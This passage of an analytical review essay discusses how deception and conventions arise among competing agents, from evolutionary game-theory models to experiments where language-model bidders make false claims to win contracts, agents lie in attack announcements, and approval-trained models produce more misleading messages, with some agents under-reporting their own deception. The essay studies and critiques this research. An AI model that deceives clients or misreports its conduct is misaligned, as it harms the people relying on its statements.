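A population can also escape a poor outcome without punishment. In 1990, the economist Arthur Robson showed how a few mutants could bring this about with a "secret handshake", a signal that the rest of the population does not use. The mutants cooperate when they recognise each other and otherwise behave like everyone else, so they do better than the rest and spread. But the handshake fails if the population already uses every available signal, and deceivers can exploit it by sending the signal and then not cooperating.

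*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models how such deceivers evolve. Each agent has preferences, which may differ from its actual payoffs, and a level of cognitive ability. Higher levels carry a larger payoff penalty but give the agent some chance of deceiving a less able opponent about what it will do. When deception fails or the two agents are equally able, they see each other's preferences, which then serve as messages. Preferences and abilities spread when they produce higher payoffs.

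Heller and Mohlin prove that, in almost all games, only outcomes with the highest total payoff can be stable. For such an outcome to be stable when agents can punish one another, the gain from deviating alone must be smaller than the effective cost of deception. They calculate this cost by dividing the cost of each higher level by its chance of deceiving an agent of the lowest level and taking the smallest result.

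In a simplified food example, suppose two agents take turns at random in each role, receivers always follow the light, and each agent either always tells the truth or always lies when sending. Two honest agents average 7, while a liar that meets an honest agent averages 8.5, a gain of 1.5. If outwitting an honest agent takes 0.3 units of food and works one time in ten, the effective cost is 3, which is more than the gain, so honesty is stable. If it works half the time, the effective cost falls to 0.6 and honesty is no longer stable. No other outcome is stable in that case, so the population may keep changing.

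The theorem identifies the outcomes that can last but does not show that a population will reach one. It also assumes that equally able agents see each other's preferences perfectly, whereas foraging robots see only lights and movements. A designer could get closer to the model by letting agents inspect one another's policies or by making deception less advantageous.

### Signals that keep a rival away

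A very simple signal can help competitors if the sender gains from the response. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) models two foragers that start at a small known reward at one end of a line. A larger reward, which neither knows about, lies at the other end. Each forager explores with a fixed probability at each step, and the two split a reward when they are in the same place. The pair often collects the most if one stays while the other explores, but each may do better by exploring too.

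Wolfe and Plotkin added a signal that one forager receives when the other finds the distant reward. The receiver can then change its exploration rate. In one example, the distant reward is four steps away and worth 2.1 times the near one. Without signals, the foragers can get stuck in an equilibrium in which both explore and collect a total of 9,357. With signals, the only equilibrium is for both to explore until one finds the distant reward, after which the other stays at the near one. The total rises to 11,362.

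Across a wide range of distances and rewards, signals increased the total by up to 20.9%. The researchers tested 925 cases in which both foragers explored in the worst equilibrium and the pair could have done better. Signals solved 149 of these (16%), with an average gain of about 5.5%. They solved 16 of the 23 cases in which both foragers would have gained from the better outcome, but only 133 of the other 902. Signals cannot help when both foragers stay at home, because neither finds anything to signal about.

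The signal in this model is automatic and always true. An honest signal benefits the finder, because a rival that stays away leaves the distant reward to the finder. But a forager that had not yet found the reward might also benefit from signalling early to keep its rival at home, and the model does not allow this. Wolfe and Plotkin leave open whether selection would favour signalling at all.

### Choosing a remedy

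The best remedy depends on what the designer can observe and change. The table compares the options, using the food example where it applies.

| Remedy | When it works | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for signals | Senders want a response, and want it more when the signal is true | Honest senders pay unless they get a refund |
| Fine false signals | The expected fine exceeds 3 and silence is not an option | Checking, wrongful fines and a sender that gains by evading the rule |
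| Pay for honest signals | The payment is between 3 and 3.5, and the receiver has to pay | Enforcing the payment |
| Repeat with changing roles | δ is at least 0.75 if roles are balanced, and partners recognise each other | Mistakes can end communication, and a known last trip removes the threat |
| Sanction those who break agreements | Most members impose sanctions | Those who punish bear a cost and may stop |
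| Make the signal automatic | Agents cannot avoid or fake the trigger | The designer has to choose what the signal reports |

If the designer controls the training score, rewarding honest signals is a good place to start. The reward can come from the score instead of another agent's food, and it gives the sender a reason to keep using the channel. The designer still needs to know where the food was, at least during training. A designer who cannot check individual signals should see whether agents can exchange roles, which requires no judgement about what a signal means. Filtering suspect messages can protect receivers in the meantime, but it leaves the sender's incentives largely unchanged.

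Fines, bonuses and refunds change the training score without changing the amount of food. The designer should therefore judge any remedy by the food the group collects, minus the resources used for signalling, checking and punishment, and compare the result with that of a population trained without the channel. A useful further test is to remove the remedy from a copy of the trained population and keep training the copy. If false signals return, the designer will have to keep the remedy in place for as long as the agents keep learning.

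## Judging competition among language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far started with signals that meant nothing. Agents built on language models start with a human language, so competition mainly changes how they use it. For example, an agent bidding for a contract may learn to promise the work in two weeks when it will take three.

An experimenter can read language-model agents' messages and compare them with the information the sender had, so false statements are easier to spot than in a swarm of robots that signal with flashing lights. It is harder to tell where the behaviour came from, because a model may have learned to bluff from its training text before it competed with another agent. The designer therefore has to know which of four processes changed the agents.

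| Process | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The situation and instructions that the designer gives the agent | Until the designer changes the prompt |
| Revised instructions | Text that the agent rewrites after seeing its results | As long as the agent keeps the text |
| Weight training | The connections inside the network | Through later sessions, unless further training undoes it |
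| Selection among agents | The number of copies of each agent in the population | Until other agents do better and replace them |

The small neural networks learned their codes by having their weights trained, and the robots evolved theirs through selection among agents. An agent that is only prompted can react to what has happened during a session, but the next session starts from the same model.

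### Is it emergent if the agents already have a language?

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied groups of 24 copies of a language model. They repeatedly paired two copies at random, and each copy chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each copy could see the results of its last five encounters, but its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a group. With each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use one letter.

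Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter and 56.3% in their third. They reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, but with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing one agent with an empty memory would not have revealed this bias.

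Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that anything emerged. They argue that agents in such a game keep the last word that matched, which mechanically favours further matches. They also suspect that the models' training data described such games and that the models reproduce the known result. When they showed a model the prompt, it identified the game as a coordination game, recommended repeating a successful choice and predicted rapid convergence.

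Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the model was describing a two-player game. When they asked several models directly, every answer described a single opponent. If each pair kept its first successful letter, different pairs would keep different letters and the group would never agree. A remembered script also doesn't explain why some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned an established letter for another without any outside pressure.

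The reply makes a good case that training text did not determine which letter won. It is less convincing about how the agents coordinated. In the two-letter version, an agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a first success and switched 97.3% of the time after a first failure. The model probably had this habit before the experiment, and the group's history then determined which letter the agents settled on.

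Whether this is emergent communication depends on the definition. Flint Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent if it arises from local interactions without a central authority, and the letters meet that test. But neither agent knows anything the other needs to know, so the letters carry no information about the world, unlike the signals in Lewis's game.

When agents compete in English, one can argue that nothing new has emerged, because a phrase like "two weeks" already has a dictionary meaning. But if every bidder promises two weeks whatever the truth, a client can no longer learn from the phrase when the work will be finished. What the phrase conveys has changed through use, as it did with the light in the food example. A designer who has a record of how the agents spoke before they competed can measure this change without deciding whether to call it "emergent".

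The naming game is weak evidence about competition, because both agents in a pair always gain or lose together. To test how easily dissenters could overturn an established letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the alternative. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. These dissenters had a fixed strategy and did not multiply, so the test measures how well a convention resists pressure but not whether selection would favour the dissenters.

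### Announcing attacks in a world with limited resources

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which 20 copies of GPT-5 mini had conflicting interests. Each agent built up industry and weapons, and could attack one neighbour per turn to seize its industry. Polluting industry and surplus weapons used up a shared biosphere, and every agent lost if it ran out within 40 turns. The researchers misled all the agents by telling them that green industry could restore the biosphere, when it could only slow the damage.

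In some runs, agents could announce whom they would attack next, or that they would not attack. These announcements were not binding and did not directly affect payoffs. Because the agents did not learn between runs, the runs without announcements serve as a silenced-channel control. The table compares runs with and without announcements for agents that could see their neighbours' resources.

| Outcome | No announcements | Announcements |
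|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the biosphere ran out | 40% | 7% |
| Runs in which several agents lasted to the end | 60% | 88% |
| Attacks per run | 303 | 334 |
| Agents alive when the run ended | 65% | 35% |

Announcements made collapse much less likely, although the agents fought slightly more. In some runs with announcements, agents also saw a record of how truthful their neighbours had been. None of those runs collapsed, but only 13% of the announcement runs without the record did, so the record cannot explain the whole improvement.

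The fall in survival from 65% to 35% is harder to interpret. The survival rate must include some agents that were alive when the biosphere ran out, even though they had lost the game, because collapse in 40% of the runs without announcements would otherwise have limited survival in those runs to 60%. Excluding these agents, survival was between 25% and 60% without announcements and between 28% and 35% with announcements. The published averages therefore do not show which condition saved more agents.

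To measure lying, Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agent did on the following turn. They counted three kinds of mismatch as lies:

- a bluff, in which the agent threatens an attack and does not carry it out
- a diversion, in which it names one target and attacks another
- a backstab, in which it promises peace and then attacks

Even without permission to lie, 44% of announcements did not match the agent's next action. This share rose to 65% with permission. Most of the increase came from diversions, which rose from 17% to 34%. Backstabs stayed between about 0.4% and 2%.

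Some of these mismatches may be changes of plan, because an agent's situation can change before its next turn. The effect of permission suggests that at least some of the others are deliberate. Having agents write down private plans and counting how often they depart from them would provide a useful baseline. A mismatch is also not necessarily a deceptive signal, because the researchers did not measure how much individual lies benefited the sender or harmed the receiver.

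Surprisingly, the group did better when agents had permission to lie. The share of the biosphere left at the end was 6 or 7 percentage points higher, and the share of agents alive was 14 or 15 points higher. This does not show that the lies themselves helped, because permission may have changed how the agents fought or made them take less notice of one another's threats. Swapping announcements between runs would help separate these explanations.

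In a final test, the researchers told agents how much of the biosphere was left. Every run that began with a small biosphere still collapsed, and every run that began with a large one still ended with several survivors. With the large biosphere, agents given this information left 57% of it, compared with 73% for agents without it. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which reports that the information reduced depletion. With the small biosphere, attacks fell from 284 to 223 per run. The overall rate of lying hardly changed, but agents bluffed more and used fewer diversions. Each condition had only five runs, so these effects are not well established.

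### More trade without more survivors

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) also measured group outcomes under competition, but varied how hard it was to survive. Sixteen agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved around a grid, where they could gather food, trade or attack each other. The agents traded 11 or 12 times when each had to consume two units of food per turn, 29 times when each had to consume five, and 8 times when each had to consume seven.

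Pasichnyk concludes that moderate pressure produces the most cooperation. However, two agents survived at five units, where trading peaked, the same number as at four units, where there were only 12 trades. A designer who measured success by trade would have preferred five units, although the group fared no better. Most settings were run only once, so even the peak in trading could be due to chance.

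In another run, survival was easy, but agents competed to reproduce. They never attacked each other, and they sent eight messages. The paper contrasts this with the absence of communication under survival pressure, but agents in the survival runs had no way to send messages. The grid and game length also differed, so the comparison cannot show that one kind of competition encourages communication more than another.

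### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

The agents in these two studies kept the instructions they started with. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let a bidder rewrite its strategy after seeing how it had done. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents compete for a contract. Each bidder has a private profile of its true abilities, costs and delivery time. The client sees only what the bidders say, while an auditor also sees the profiles and counts the false claims. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor.

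In one scenario, a client wants an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs at least $3,500 and 21 days, and the other needs at least $6,500 and 10 days. Neither bidder can meet both conditions, but either can promise to. The client's instructions list explicit promises to meet the conditions as a reason to choose a bidder.

Six models were tested as bidders. The instructions allowed bidders to misrepresent themselves in one setting and did not mention deception in the other. After a session, one of the two bidders learned whether it had won, reflected on why, and revised its strategy once. The table shows the results from the setting that allowed deception.

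| Model | Sessions with a false claim, before | After revision | Contracts won, before | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 94% | 98% | 12% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 92% | 94% | 4% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2 | 94% | 96% | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 96% | 8% | 46% |
| Grok-4 | 90% | 90% | 10% | 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 94% | 98% | 6% | 46% |

When the instructions did not mention deception, bidders already made false claims in 84–94% of sessions before revision, and in 90–98% afterwards. Their win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%.

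Most of the deception was therefore present before any agent had revised anything. Revision then raised the share of turns with a false claim by 6 to 20 percentage points. In the neutral version, where the prompt favoured neither honesty nor deception, the agents' reflections also show that they often chose to deceive. But win rates rose far more than the rates of false claims, and GPT-5 won much more often while lying in slightly fewer sessions. The revised bidders may have lied more effectively or simply become better at selling.

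The starting win rates are also suspiciously low. They match the results from a format in which each bidder submits a single proposal. No model won more than 12% of contracts in that format as either the first or second bidder, even though the client is told to name a winner every time. In the longer debates, the two bidders' win rates do add up to 100%, so part of the rise may come from a change in the format or in how the researchers counted wins. If the client always named a winner after revision, the opponent that had not revised its strategy still won more often in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and setting.

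### What honest guidance changed

Ying and colleagues also tried steering the revision. They compared neutral reflection with two guided versions, using three of the models and ten scenarios. One version told the bidder to win at all costs and treat ethics as secondary. The other told it not to lie because being caught would ruin its reputation, although reputation was not part of the game.

Bidders given honesty guidance could still win, and Gemini won every contract. The researchers conclude that honesty requires more rhetorical effort, because a measure they call deception intensity rose from about 3.7 to between 5.3 and 5.4 for Gemini and Kimi. But they define this measure as the number of distinct false claims per session, so the guidance increased the total number of false claims even though it reduced the share of turns that contained one. The experiment therefore compares two kinds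 of guidance rather than honest and dishonest bidders.

The researchers next tested strategies that bidders had developed in one scenario on nine others. Without revision, bidders won between 11% and 22% of contracts. With deception guidance, Gemini and Qwen won every contract, while Qwen with honesty guidance won 67%. The researchers infer that deception transfers better than honesty. But 67% of nine scenarios is six wins instead of nine, and if each scenario counts once, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The bidders with honesty guidance were also probably still making false claims, so their lower win rate is little evidence about honesty itself.

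Deception guidance also made agents' reports of their own conduct less complete. After neutral or honesty-guided revision, agents acknowledged all the deception the auditor had found, but after deception-guided revision, Gemini acknowledged 67% of it and Qwen 70%.

### Was deception evolutionarily stable?

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but they did not test whether it is one. One bidder revised its instructions once while its opponent stayed the same, and they did not copy successful strategies into a larger population. They also did not run an invasion test, such as placing a few honest bidders among deceptive ones.

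A simple model shows what they would need to measure. Suppose bidders meet at random, two bidders of the same kind each win half the time, and a deceptive bidder beats an honest one with probability w. If a fraction q of bidders are deceptive, the win rates are

deceptive: (1 − q)w + q/2

honest: (1 − q)/2 + q(1 − w).

The difference is w − ½ for any q. If w is above ½, deception spreads from any starting share and honest bidders cannot invade. The experiment does not give a value for w, because nearly all its bidders made false claims.

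The client's behaviour also affects w. In the experiment, the client never found out whether the winner had told the truth, so it could not become more sceptical. A strategy that is stable under those conditions may not last if the client can learn. For example, suppose a deceptive bidder beats an honest one 80% of the time when nobody checks, but always loses if the client catches the lie. If the client catches 37.5% of lies, the deceptive bidder wins half the time (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5), so honesty does better above that rate.

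In this model, bidders gain nothing from deception once they all use it, because each again wins half the time. Any lasting loss falls on the client, but the experiment did not measure it. It recorded who won and how many false claims they made, but not whether the winner could do the work on time and within budget. In the online shop example, hiring the first bidder would delay the client's launch by at least a week, and hiring the second would exceed its budget by at least $1,500. The harm from a lie depends on which of these is worse and whom the client would otherwise have hired.

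With the information they already have, the researchers could score each contract by how well the winner's true profile meets the client's needs, then compare the scores with those of a client that chooses at random and one that can see the profiles. The first comparison would show whether listening to bidders is better than ignoring them, and the second would show how much worse the client does because of the bidders' false claims.

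Using GPT-4o as both the client and the auditor is a smaller problem. Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions and agreed with the client's choice in 96% of cases. They also largely agreed with the auditor about which turns were deceptive, so the counts of false claims are reasonably trustworthy. However, agreement about who made the better offer does not show that the client received good work.

### Training models on what an audience prefers

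Training a model's weights makes lasting changes that are harder to inspect than revised instructions, which a designer can read and delete. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience with sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou also instructed the models to stay truthful.

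The model wrote two versions of a text about each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different personal descriptions, who gave their thoughts and chose the version they preferred. In the first training method, the model learned to imitate the version the majority chose. In the second, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the simulated people's thoughts.

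El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new examples per task. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two. The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the audience preferred the trained model's message 55% of the time.

| Task and model | Gain with the audience | Misleading messages, before | After |
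|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, the messages became both more popular and more misleading. The paper mostly reports the increases in relative terms, which makes them look larger. The 188.6% rise in disinformation from Qwen on social media, for example, was from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. This is still the clearest result, because GPT-4o checked the posts three times and the trained model's figures were far higher each time.

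The result for sales is much weaker. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The deceptive share of Llama's pitches rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%, which is the 14.0% increase. In two of the three checks, GPT-4o found the same share of misleading pitches before and after training, so nearly all of the rise comes from the third.

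The misleading messages also cannot explain most of the audience's approval. If every additional misleading sales pitch from Llama had turned an even contest into a certain win, its win rate would have risen by 0.16 points, but it actually rose by 5.9. For Qwen on social media, the same calculation gives 1.6 points out of 7.5. The training seems to have made the messages more appealing in other ways, with false content partly a by-product. Llama's social media posts, for example, became more popular while containing less disinformation.

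El and Zou tested whether the gains extended to real people by showing participants pairs of Llama's sales pitches. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with the simulated audience. This supports the claim that training made the pitches more persuasive, but it does not show that the participants were deceived or would have been unhappy with the products.

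The increases in misleading content were less consistent when the researchers repeated the training with another simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and similar characteristics. The gains in approval were about as large as with the first audience, or larger. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% on average, and populist rhetoric in election statements, which the researchers also treat as a harm, rose by 19.3%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly less common. El and Zou conclude that the effect depends on the audience and the kind of harmful content.

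They also acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims, which could reduce the problem. A simulated audience may also favour messages that resemble its own style. Because the comparison is with the original model, some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself. Training another copy on randomly chosen versions would show how much the audience's preferences contributed.

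The competition was also limited. During training, the two versions came from the same model, so no rival could adapt. As in the bidding experiment, one side's win was the other's loss. The study shows that training for approval can make some messages less truthful, but it did not measure whether customers, voters or readers ended up worse off.

### Testing selection among agents

None of these studies copied successful agents together with their ways of communicating. Pasichnyk's run with reproduction came closest, as offspring inherited a mixture of their parents' scores for strength, speed and other attributes. But the same language model made every decision, so an agent that benefited from a certain kind of message could not pass the habit on. The run also produced only three offspring.

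A designer could test selection by treating each agent's written strategy as its genome. For bidders, the designer would copy the strategies that win the most contracts and occasionally have a model reword one as a mutation. The client should receive accurate information about how past contracts turned out, so that it can adapt too. The designer could then run the invasion test in both directions. The auditor should check what each agent actually says, because reading the strategies is not enough to classify them, as the honesty-guided bidders showed.

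The other checks need small changes for language-model agents. The silenced-channel control requires no retraining if the agents only follow prompts, but agents that revise their instructions have to start again without the channel. Scrambling can introduce messages that mention a price or a rival absent from the current session, so it is better to swap messages between sessions that share a scenario but have different private profiles.

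To test whether conflicting interests cause a fault, the designer has to change whatever shapes the agents. Telling an agent to care about the group changes its prompt, but deceptive strategies can still spread if the designer keeps copying the bidders that win the most contracts. In the bidding example, the designer would instead copy the strategies that led to the best results for the client's project. When training weights, the designer would choose between two sales pitches by how satisfied buyers are with the product, not by which pitch they prefer.

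The results may hold only for the models tested. In the naming game, the same convention could be fragile in a group based on one model and very hard to overturn in a group based on another. A designer who replaces the underlying model should therefore repeat the tests, even if the instructions and scoring stay the same.
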